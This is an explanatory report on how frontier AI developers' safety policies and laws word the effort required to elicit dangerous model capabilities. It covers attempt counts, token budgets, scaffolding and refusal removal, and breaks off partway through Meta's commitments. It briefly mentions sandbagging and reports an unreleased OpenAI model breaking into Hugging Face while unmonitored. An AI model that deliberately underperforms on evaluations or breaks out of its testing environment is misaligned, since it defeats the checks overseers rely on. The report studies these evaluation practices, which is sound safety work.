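# How frontier AI safety policies, the EU Code of Practice and state laws word the effort required to find a model's capabilities

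## What is capability elicitation, and why do rules need to say how hard to try?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. These are chiefly the abilities to help with biological or chemical weapons, automate cyberattacks, and do AI research with little human involvement. Since September 2023, a growing number of these companies have published frontier safety policies, which describe how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in December 2025. The European Union, California and New York have also set rules for how developers assess these risks.

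Capability elicitation is the technical work of bringing out what a model can do. A test score depends on the model and on how testers prompt it, which tools they give it, how long they let it work and how many attempts they allow. Under-elicitation is testing that shows less ability than the model would display if the testers used more effort or skill. If a rule attaches duties to a dangerous ability but lets testers decide how hard to look for it, the testers partly decide whether the duties apply. An effort clause is the passage in a policy, code or law that is meant to set how hard they must look.

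### Thresholds and determinations

Most frontier safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or other duties once a model reaches them. For example, Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was current in December 2025, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help novices (people with basic relevant training) create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

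No one can test for that directly, because it would mean having novices make a weapon, so evaluators use indirect tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common ones. Testers may compare a new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe. They may check for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory troubleshooting. Or they may have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they get.

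The developer then uses the results to make a capability determination, its formal finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download and modify. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after OpenAI had used its own training tools to make the model more dangerous.

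If a model completes a dangerous task under fair conditions, it has the ability, however the testers got there, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with the prompt, tools and budget they used. So a finding that a model is below a threshold is partly a claim that the testers tried hard enough. The developer also has a stake in the result, because a finding that the model has reached the threshold can lead to new safeguards and a later release.

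### The means of elicitation

Prompting takes the least work. Testers reword the task, add worked examples or ask the model to reason in steps. Scaffolding, which takes more work, is software that lets the model use tools, plan and carry out a job in many steps, for instance by running code, reading the error message and trying again. The tools matter too, since a model with a web browser and a command line can do things it cannot do in a chat window.

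Testers can also give the model more attempts at a task, or more test-time compute, which is the computing power it can use while working. They usually measure this compute in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The model can use extra tokens for one long attempt, which gives it room to notice and fix mistakes, or for several short attempts in parallel.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a narrower set of examples. It can add skill in a domain or remove a model's habit of refusing. Developers train their public models to decline dangerous requests, so testers can mistake a refusal for an inability unless they check. For that reason, many developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without safety refusals. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that attackers with few resources can already get past refusals through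 jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safety training) or basic fine-tuning. These methods don't fully address sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.

The concern behind effort clauses predates most of the clauses. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the techniques of the day and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques, it was more than five times the original amount, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models are long obsolete. METR (2024) set out a procedure in which evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and treat those that more work would easily fix differently from those that look like real limits. By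 July 2026, guidance for third-party evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, included elicitation experiments.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing *k* times in a row is 0.95^*k*, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is about 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

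Suppose a developer considers the model capable of the task if it has at least a 50% chance of solving it within the attempts allowed. The same model would fall short with thirteen attempts, which give it a 49% chance, but qualify with fourteen, which give it a 51% chance.

Published cybersecurity evaluations have allowed models very different numbers of attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tabulates several of them. The British and American government institutes allowed 10 attempts in their joint report on OpenAI's o1, OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 46% in 12 and 79% in 30.

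Real attempts are rarely independent, though, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a given problem. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study behind the gpt-oss decision, allowed for this by replacing *k* in the formula with *k*^α. When α is 1, the attempts are independent, and when it is smaller, each new attempt counts for less than the one before. The right-hand column below uses α = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

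| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success, independent attempts | Same, with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 15% |
| 12 | 46% | 16% |
| 30 | 79% | 24% |
| 50 | 92% | 30% |

Correlation greatly slows the rise in the score, but the score at fifty attempts is still six times the score at one. An average can also hide how successes are spread across tasks. A 5% score across a hundred tasks might mean that the model has a 5% chance of solving each, or that it always solves five and never solves the other ninety-five. Extra attempts would not raise the score in the second case, and only task-by-task results would show which case applies.

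The right number of attempts depends on how many an attacker could realistically make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but likely to deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction between settings that an attacker can reset and those where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks after several failures. For resettable settings, they recommend that assessors raise the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

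### How far elicitation has moved measured scores

The most systematic recent measurements concern test-time compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold and had five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without it. The researchers compared scores at the token budget typical of published evaluations with scores at a much larger one.

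On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which poses expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points, and nearly doubling the budget on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added the same amount. The two large gains are rough averages with error ranges almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Letting a model submit more than one answer added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark, but this gain overlaps with the gain from longer budgets, so the two cannot be added together.

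The flat result for programming may reflect the usual budget there, which was already 16 million tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of these researchers work, has also measured from a lower starting point. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI paper, reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Whether extra effort makes a difference therefore depends on how much effort the tester had already put in.

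Larger token budgets have the steepest effects in cybersecurity. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reran private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Later AISI work found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks one recent model could solve four times out of five from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The average run at the 50-million limit in the March study cost around $10, so governments are not the only ones who could afford this effort.

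Scaffolding has had less controlled study. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports an independent researcher's experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance, that tested five models on 139 general-assistant tasks under three scaffolds, with three attempts at each task. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to scaffolding, but the results did not support this.

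Refusals can distort test results more than anything else. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a set of free-response questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained away the refusals and gave the model further training in biology and web browsing, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. But on cyber tasks, which the model had never refused, none of the additional elicitation methods they tried improved its score by more than four points.

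So the same amount of extra work can make no difference on one test and reverse the conclusion on another, and no standard correction, such as adding ten points to every score, would repair a weak test. There also isn't always a natural place to stop. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models on the AISI hacking exercises were still improving when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens, and AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same improvement. A tester told only to "try hard" could keep doubling the budget until the money ran out. Past some point, the test would represent an attacker with more resources than any real one has. The Frontier Model Forum's answer is to match the effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, with some margin because techniques keep improving after release. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide which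 adversary to consider, with what resources, and how much margin to add. An effort clause lets a rule settle those choices before anyone has seen the score.

### Four kinds of text, four questions

Effort clauses, where they exist, sit in four kinds of text.

- Company policies are documents that each developer writes for itself and can revise.
- The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that companies may sign, and it has an express standard for elicitation, "at least a state-of-the-art level", with its own definition of the term.
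- California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which must describe among other things how they define and assess capability thresholds.
- New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

Four questions make the wordings comparable. The company examples below come from the versions of the safety policies that METR compared in December 2025. Developers revise these policies often, so the examples illustrate kinds of wording and may not match what each company promises today.

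1. How firm is the promise? Anthropic wrote that it "will" consider the gains from resources a realistic attacker would have. Google DeepMind wrote that "we seek to equip" the model with appropriate scaffolding, which commits it to an aim. Meta wrote that it "may" take an attacker's costs into account, which commits it to nothing.

2. What is the yardstick, the thing against which the clause measures effort? It can be an attacker, as in Anthropic's text, or the state of the art, as in the EU Code. An attacker is a usable yardstick only if the reader knows which one. Wallace and colleagues spelled theirs out: technically skilled, able to collect specialist data, and with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise, gave Microsoft's wording 75% on this point and held back the rest partly because Microsoft had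 not described the resources it assumed attackers to have.

3. Which means does the clause name? The Abu Dhabi company G42 listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use. Amazon promised "maximal capability evaluations", and the passage that METR excerpted names no technique. Even a named technique can be thin. "Fine-tuning" covers an afternoon's work and a seven-figure training run alike, and a promise of repeated attempts means little without a number.

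4. Who can check? It may be only the developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the model, or a public authority that can demand records. Checking also depends on what the developer discloses. AISI asks evaluators to publish their token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, because a reader who sees only a low score cannot tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early.

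## What effort do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise, and how has the wording changed?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic promised to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous help from its models. OpenAI aimed to measure everything an attacker could extract. Google DeepMind wrote that it would seek to equip its models with appropriate scaffolding. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its standard and Google DeepMind had added a few words to its sentence. OpenAI had kept its wording but had also published a second document, for regulators, that omitted most of the detail.

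The latest dated version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and the company's *Frontier safety* page listed nothing newer in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but *Path to Astra*, its 1 September post about a new model, still linked to the 2025 version. Any of the three may have changed again before December.

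| Company | Text at the end of 2025 | Latest dated text | Change to the effort clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Still version 2, with a rewrite under way | None, but OpenAI's regulatory document of 28 May 2026 has a weaker one |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind added inference compute |

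### Anthropic: from 1% of compute to "significant effort"

According to Anthropic's changelog, the testing method in its first policy, from September 2023, included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the threshold. If the 1% referred to training compute, a model that cost $100 million to train would have had an elicitation budget of $1 million, enough to cover a typical fine-tuning method in Davidson and colleagues' survey. A fixed budget doesn't guarantee skilled elicitation, because a team can waste it, but an outsider with access to the accounts could have checked the spending. None of the three companies' current policies contains anything so easy to check.

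Anthropic removed the figure in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024. It instead made a general commitment to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would improve performance on the same tasks. It explained that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

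Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the resulting clause, which required Anthropic to demonstrate that researchers could not elicit sufficiently useful results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". The word "demonstrate" put the burden of proof on Anthropic. A low score was not enough unless the company could also explain why a better-equipped attacker would do no better. The word "extrapolate" let testers use less time or money than an attacker might and infer what the attacker could achieve. Anthropic did not explain how to make that inference, and the clause did not define a realistic attacker.

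Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak or steal a model, so it promised to test versions without safety training. It also promised to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. "Consider" is a weak verb, because a tester can estimate the gain from a better scaffold without building one. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to a minimum of basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

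Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it needed stronger safeguards before release.

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. It must have dropped the effort clause then, because the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 mention no change to it. One line about effort remains, in reference to Risk Reports, the assessments that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. The company says it "will put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

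That is still a firm promise, but it no longer includes a standard for what counts as "significant". A week of prompting might qualify, and so might a year of fine-tuning. The wording doesn't specify a technique, and Anthropic no longer commits to basic fine-tuning, to tests on models without safety training, or to forecasts of how much capability further work would add, though it may well still do all of these.

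Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 with the general aims of reinforcing what had worked, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic explains only broadly why it leaves the tests open, saying that AI is moving too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is a fair reason for not listing tests but a poor one for dropping the requirement to match a realistic attacker, which stays meaningful however much the tests change.

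The policy's new structure may explain more of the change in wording. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A capability determination could therefore stop a launch, so it mattered a great deal how hard the testers had looked. Anthropic now recommends the strictest safeguards for the whole industry but will not promise to follow them alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Because each determination now has smaller consequences, there is less need for a strict rule about how to reach one. This is an inference from the structure of the policy, and Anthropic does not give it as a reason.

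Version 3.4 still describes an attacker in one of its new thresholds, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The attacker is a well-resourced team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. This is a better description of an adversary than the one in version 2.2's effort clause. A careful evaluator would conclude that the tests should give the model what such a team would give it, but version 3.4 does not require this.

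Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's testing. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to document the evaluations of every model covered and their results, but it does not promise to include token budgets or numbers of attempts. External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and when redactions stop readers of the public version from judging Anthropic's conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. The reviewers assess the strength of the reasoning, so they could object to a test run with too little effort. A separate third-party review, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

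Where California's SB 53 or another law requires more than version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic addresses the extra requirements in separate compliance documents. Its voluntary policy no longer includes the promise in the missing clause, but Anthropic may have made a similar commitment in those documents.

### OpenAI: a detailed clause and a thinner copy

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed of the three. The target is "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from the model that OpenAI plans to release. But OpenAI's evaluations "are intended to approximate" that capability, so an honest attempt that fell well short would arguably still comply.

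Some of OpenAI's thresholds are better guides than others to how much effort a test needs. For biology and chemistry, the High threshold refers to a novice using the model, while the more severe Critical threshold refers to an expert developing a new kind of threat. An expert could get more out of a model than a novice could, so the two levels call for different tests. The High threshold for cybersecurity describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but doesn't specify the attacker's skill or funding.

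OpenAI then specifies that testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". "Best" is a demanding standard, but it is unclear whether a scaffold that only OpenAI has counts as available. The highest settings would cover the amount of reasoning a customer can select, but an attacker can also run the model repeatedly, and the clause sets neither a number of attempts nor a token budget.

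OpenAI tailors its effort to the access it expects people to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do before releasing a model's weights. This is reasonable for people who can reach a model only through OpenAI's service, because they cannot retrain it as they like, but someone who stole the weights could. OpenAI deals with theft through security controls, but the relevant controls become mandatory when a model reaches the High threshold. If a model tests just below that threshold but would reach it with fine-tuning, OpenAI could guard it less closely, and a thief could then do the fine-tuning. The clause avoids this gap only if OpenAI counts theft as part of the access it expects.

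OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It promises to incorporate this uncertainty into its assessments, watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

In its changelog, OpenAI describes the change as adding detail on elicitation to make clear that it will consider a range of techniques. Another part of the same revision tends to make testing less thorough. Because releases were coming faster, OpenAI wanted "scalable" evaluations, meaning automated tests run on every covered model before deployment. Deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, follows if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. If the automated results stay below thresholds OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further.

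Outsiders have little information for judging how thoroughly OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI brings in third-party evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and third-party evaluation is available and feasible. It promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, but may summarise or redact what it publishes.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of the safety framework the company keeps under the EU Code.

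The effort wording in this text is much shorter. OpenAI's risk assessment "includes state-of-the-art evaluations", a phrase that resembles the EU Code's wording. The sentence about lower bounds is almost unchanged, but the description of testing no longer mentions the adversary, the highest settings, the version that rarely refuses or the best available scaffolds. The text doesn't mention fine-tuning. For harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the document covers, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, so elicitation is hardly relevant to that risk.

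OpenAI also promises to include appropriate safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but does not say how large they will be. It reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This is more cautious than anything in the Preparedness Framework's rules for determinations, but OpenAI describes it as past practice and does not promise to continue it.

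OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices and that the older one may go beyond what the law requires. This makes the omissions understandable, but the document written for regulators still has a weaker effort clause than the voluntary one.

OpenAI may not keep the stronger clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI no longer thought the Preparedness Framework fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The existing clause might not have helped, since it covers models that OpenAI plans to release. The framework extends to earlier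 versions only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk during development, so a model may not be tested at all if the forecast is too low.

### Google DeepMind: the same verb, with more computing power

In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, announced by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), Google DeepMind made a modest commitment on effort: "we seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding". Version 3.1 broadened this to "we seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". The aim is to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model", taking into account the specific threats behind each threshold.

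The verb is unchanged, so the clause still states only an aim, and "appropriate" lets the company judge whether it has met that aim. The addition of inference compute still matters, because inference compute (also called test-time compute) made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests. The earlier clause mentioned only scaffolding and so left out one of the larger sources of error. But a tester could use far less compute than AISI did and still call the amount appropriate.

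Google DeepMind frames the assessment around what a model could contribute to a threat "without appropriate mitigations". Refusals are a mitigation, so, read strictly, the clause rules out counting a refusal as an inability. It would be clearer if the company had stated this explicitly, and the clause does not mention fine-tuning or a helpful-only model.

The list of changes in version 3.1 includes more detail on risk management. Google DeepMind gives no reason there for the new elicitation wording.

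Google DeepMind carries out the full assessment, with its scaffolding and compute, before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it can skip this for small, low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has become materially more capable, partly using general benchmarks. It may then run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the threshold, so an updated model can reach the public with less testing than the original.

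Google DeepMind "may engage" outsiders where appropriate. It aims to share information with governments if a model has reached one of its main thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim does not cover findings that a model has reached no threshold, which are the findings an outsider would most want to check for under-elicitation. Version 3.1 does not name a law it is meant to satisfy.

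### Showing that a capability is absent, and reporting that nobody found it

When a model scores below a threshold, a company can report that its testers did not find the capability, but it needs an extra step to claim that the model lacks it.

Let *M* be the best result the testers obtained, *C* the best result an attacker could obtain, and *T* the threshold, all on the same scale. If *M* reaches *T*, then *C* does too, because *C* is at least as high as *M*. If *M* falls short, the testers have to argue that an attacker could improve on their result by no more than some margin *g*, and that *M* + *g* is still below *T*.

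Suppose the threshold on a test is 60% and the model scores 45%. Larger token budgets added roughly 12 points on two of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, and a margin of that size would put the model at 57%, below the threshold. Extra answers added up to 17 points in the same study, and that margin would put the model at 62%, above the threshold. The determination therefore depends on the margin, which the test did not measure.

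Running the same test more often helps only a little. If a model fails a task thirty times in a row and the attempts are independent, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its chance of success per attempt is below about 10%. After ten failures, they could say only that it is below about 26%. Neither limit applies to an attacker with a better scaffold, because the model's chance of success may then be different.

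Of the three 2025 texts, only Anthropic's version 2.2 committed a company to this extra step. Anthropic had to defend some view of *g* to demonstrate that researchers could not get useful results and to extrapolate from them to attackers. In version 3.4, it commits to discussing whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and to giving its reasoning. A good Risk Report could contain the same argument, but Anthropic could also publish a report without it.

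With its caveat about lower bounds, OpenAI in effect admits that *g* is greater than zero. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that evaluations do give a lower bound, but that the whole point is to get an upper one. The objection is right about the sentence it quotes. OpenAI would presumably point to the next sentence, on incorporating the uncertainty, but it does not explain how it does this, and the Safety Advisory Group can clear a model on the automated results alone. The framework mentions a conservative upper bound only in its entry on sandbagging.

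Google DeepMind comes closer to having a margin, because it sets "alert thresholds" a little below its main thresholds. A model that crosses one triggers a closer look and a response plan. The company says this gap allows for models improving before the next assessment. The gap would have to be wider to also cover attackers who are better at elicitation than Google DeepMind's testers, and the framework doesn't specify its size. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached no threshold, the company deems the risk acceptable.

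OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much it can matter whether a company acts when it cannot rule out a capability or waits for positive evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on Astra. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced that it now believed the model met the threshold. If it had waited for positive evidence, it would have acted up to 25 days later. Version 2 of the framework did not clearly require the earlier step, because the options it lists for the Safety Advisory Group are to find that the model has crossed the threshold, to find that it has not, or to ask for more research.

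No finite set of tests covers every scaffold that someone might build next year, so a company that insisted on certainty that a model lacks a dangerous capability would have to treat every strong model as dangerous and restrict some that are harmless. The dispute is about how large a margin to demand and who has to argue for it. Weak wording does little harm when a model is far below a threshold, because the model would pass under almost any margin, but it does more harm as models get closer to the threshold.

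### Matching an attacker, and matching a likely product

Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's current one measure effort against someone trying to do harm. Google DeepMind measures it against the systems people will probably build with the model. These standards can require quite different tests.

If customers will mostly use a model as a coding assistant, a test based on that use would give it a code editor, a command line and a budget that a paying customer would accept, and would probably leave its refusals in place. An attacker would try to remove the refusals. He might also run the model 500 times and keep the one attempt that worked, which no customer would tolerate in a product. If each attempt at a hacking task has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give the attacker about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

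A standard based on what an attacker could do is not always the stricter one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, and Google DeepMind's main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats concerns actors with low to medium resources. Few such people could write a good research agent, but they could subscribe to one. A company that tested only what a novice could build alone would underestimate what a novice can do with a commercial product that skilled engineers have spent months improving. A sensible test would assume that the attacker has the best product he can get, plus whatever he could add to it.

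OpenAI's current call for the best scaffolds available would cover good commercial tools if testers read "available" broadly. Google DeepMind's current clause is about products but also refers to specific threats, so its testers have grounds for considering attackers and going beyond the ordinary product. The clause does not specify which takes priority if the product and the threat call for different tests, for instance over refusals.

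In the document's note on thresholds for AI research, Google DeepMind accepts that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research itself because, as a frontier developer, it does not expect any other group to try much harder than it does to use models for that purpose. It may therefore judge these thresholds partly by how much its models have sped up its own work.

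Anthropic now uses a similar method. Its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. This second condition depends mainly on the observed or expected pace of progress, so a badly designed test is less likely to hide that the threshold has been met. The drawback is that such evidence can come late. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than in the past as a result. A company can confirm that only after it has happened.

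## What do other developers promise, and which say nothing about effort?

Seven of the twelve frontier safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 contained some commitment on capability elicitation. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies were Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and G42. METR found no such commitment from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA. It had found commitments from the same seven companies in its March 2025 edition.

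METR counted only whether a policy contained a commitment, so a "may" from Meta counted as much as a "will" from G42. Silence about effort matters more in a policy with capability thresholds, because weak testing could lead to a false finding that a model is below one. Nine of the twelve policies had thresholds, and of those only Magic's and xAI's were silent about effort. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no thresholds, so weak testing could mislead them about a model but could not produce that false finding.

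Several companies have rewritten their policies since then, partly because of new laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta and xAI among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's effort clause is now much more detailed, but xAI still doesn't have one.

### Microsoft keeps a realistic attacker as its yardstick

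Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, promises "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" and says testers' resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". Microsoft kept this standard almost word for word from 2025, while Anthropic dropped a very similar one in the same month as Microsoft's revision. Microsoft's "should" is weaker than the "demonstrate" in Anthropic's old clause, but a reviewer could still object to a test that gave the model far fewer resources than an attacker would.

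The reviewer would have to guess how much that is, because Microsoft describes the people in its thresholds mainly by skill, such as an expert with a PhD or someone with a STEM education, and gives no budgets. Matching testers' resources to an attacker's also doesn't suit every risk on Microsoft's list. In 2026 it added loss of control, where the danger may come from the model itself and there may be no attacker to match. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for this.

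Microsoft lists fine-tuning "or" prompting and scaffolding as ways to find a model's capabilities. Prompting and scaffolding could include having several copies of the model work together or giving it whichever tools raise its performance most. Because of the "or", a team could skip fine-tuning and still comply.

A larger weakness is that the clause covers only what Microsoft calls deeper capability assessment. A model undergoes this assessment only if it first shows frontier-level ability on benchmarks of general skills such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft repeats this screening at least every six months to pick up gains from fine-tuning and tools, but sets no standard of effort for it. If testers run the benchmarks with a poor scaffold, the model may never reach the tests that the effort clause covers.

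Microsoft requires the executives who approve a release, or their delegates, to judge whether staff made a "good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". Good faith is a low bar because an honest team can still be bad at elicitation, but the sign-off at least gives an internal auditor a decision to question. Microsoft also requires each evaluation to come with a statement of its assumptions and any doubts about its validity.

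### Amazon promises the maximum and doesn't say how

Amazon has the most ambitious wording of any company here. It promises to run "maximal capability evaluations" before deploying any frontier model, to find "the outer bounds" of the model's critical capabilities. Taken literally, this means finding an upper bound on what anyone could get from the model, which no finite set of tests can provide.

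The full document doesn't explain how Amazon would get close. It lists automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. Testers can run any of these with a lot of effort or very little. Amazon doesn't commit to fine-tuning, better scaffolds, larger token budgets or a version of the model without refusals. It plans to test its safeguards separately afterwards, which suggests that the maximal tests are meant to leave them out, but the document doesn't say so.

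Amazon's thresholds describe attackers, such as a moderately skilled hacker with undergraduate-level knowledge, but its effort clause doesn't mention them. If testers stopped after a week, a critic could say only that they had not reached the maximum, and that would be just as true if they stopped after a year.

Amazon's framework dates from February 2025, and the company appears not to have replaced it. Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary", so it may have reviewed the text without changing it.

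### Meta's clause has grown from an aim into a procedure

In 2025 Meta wrote that it prepared the tested model in a way that "seeks to account for" the tools a particular threat actor might use. It also said it "may" consider the actor's costs and other barriers, such as access to laboratories. Meta could therefore give less weight to an attack it judged too expensive, even if the model was capable of it.

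The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps both sentences. Meta announced it on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework no longer ties the tools to a particular threat actor, so testers now have to consider any tools in the current ecosystem that could enhance the model. Meta also says it assigns risk levels "with maximum elicitation in mind" and follows best practices to avoid underestimating a model.

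The new commitments for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, are more specific than anything in the other policies:

- Meta will give the model a scaffold optimised for the task.
- It will allow a "generous" token budget, up to the model's maximum context length or the point where performance stops improving.
- It will read records of the runs to look for failures that would be easy to fix.

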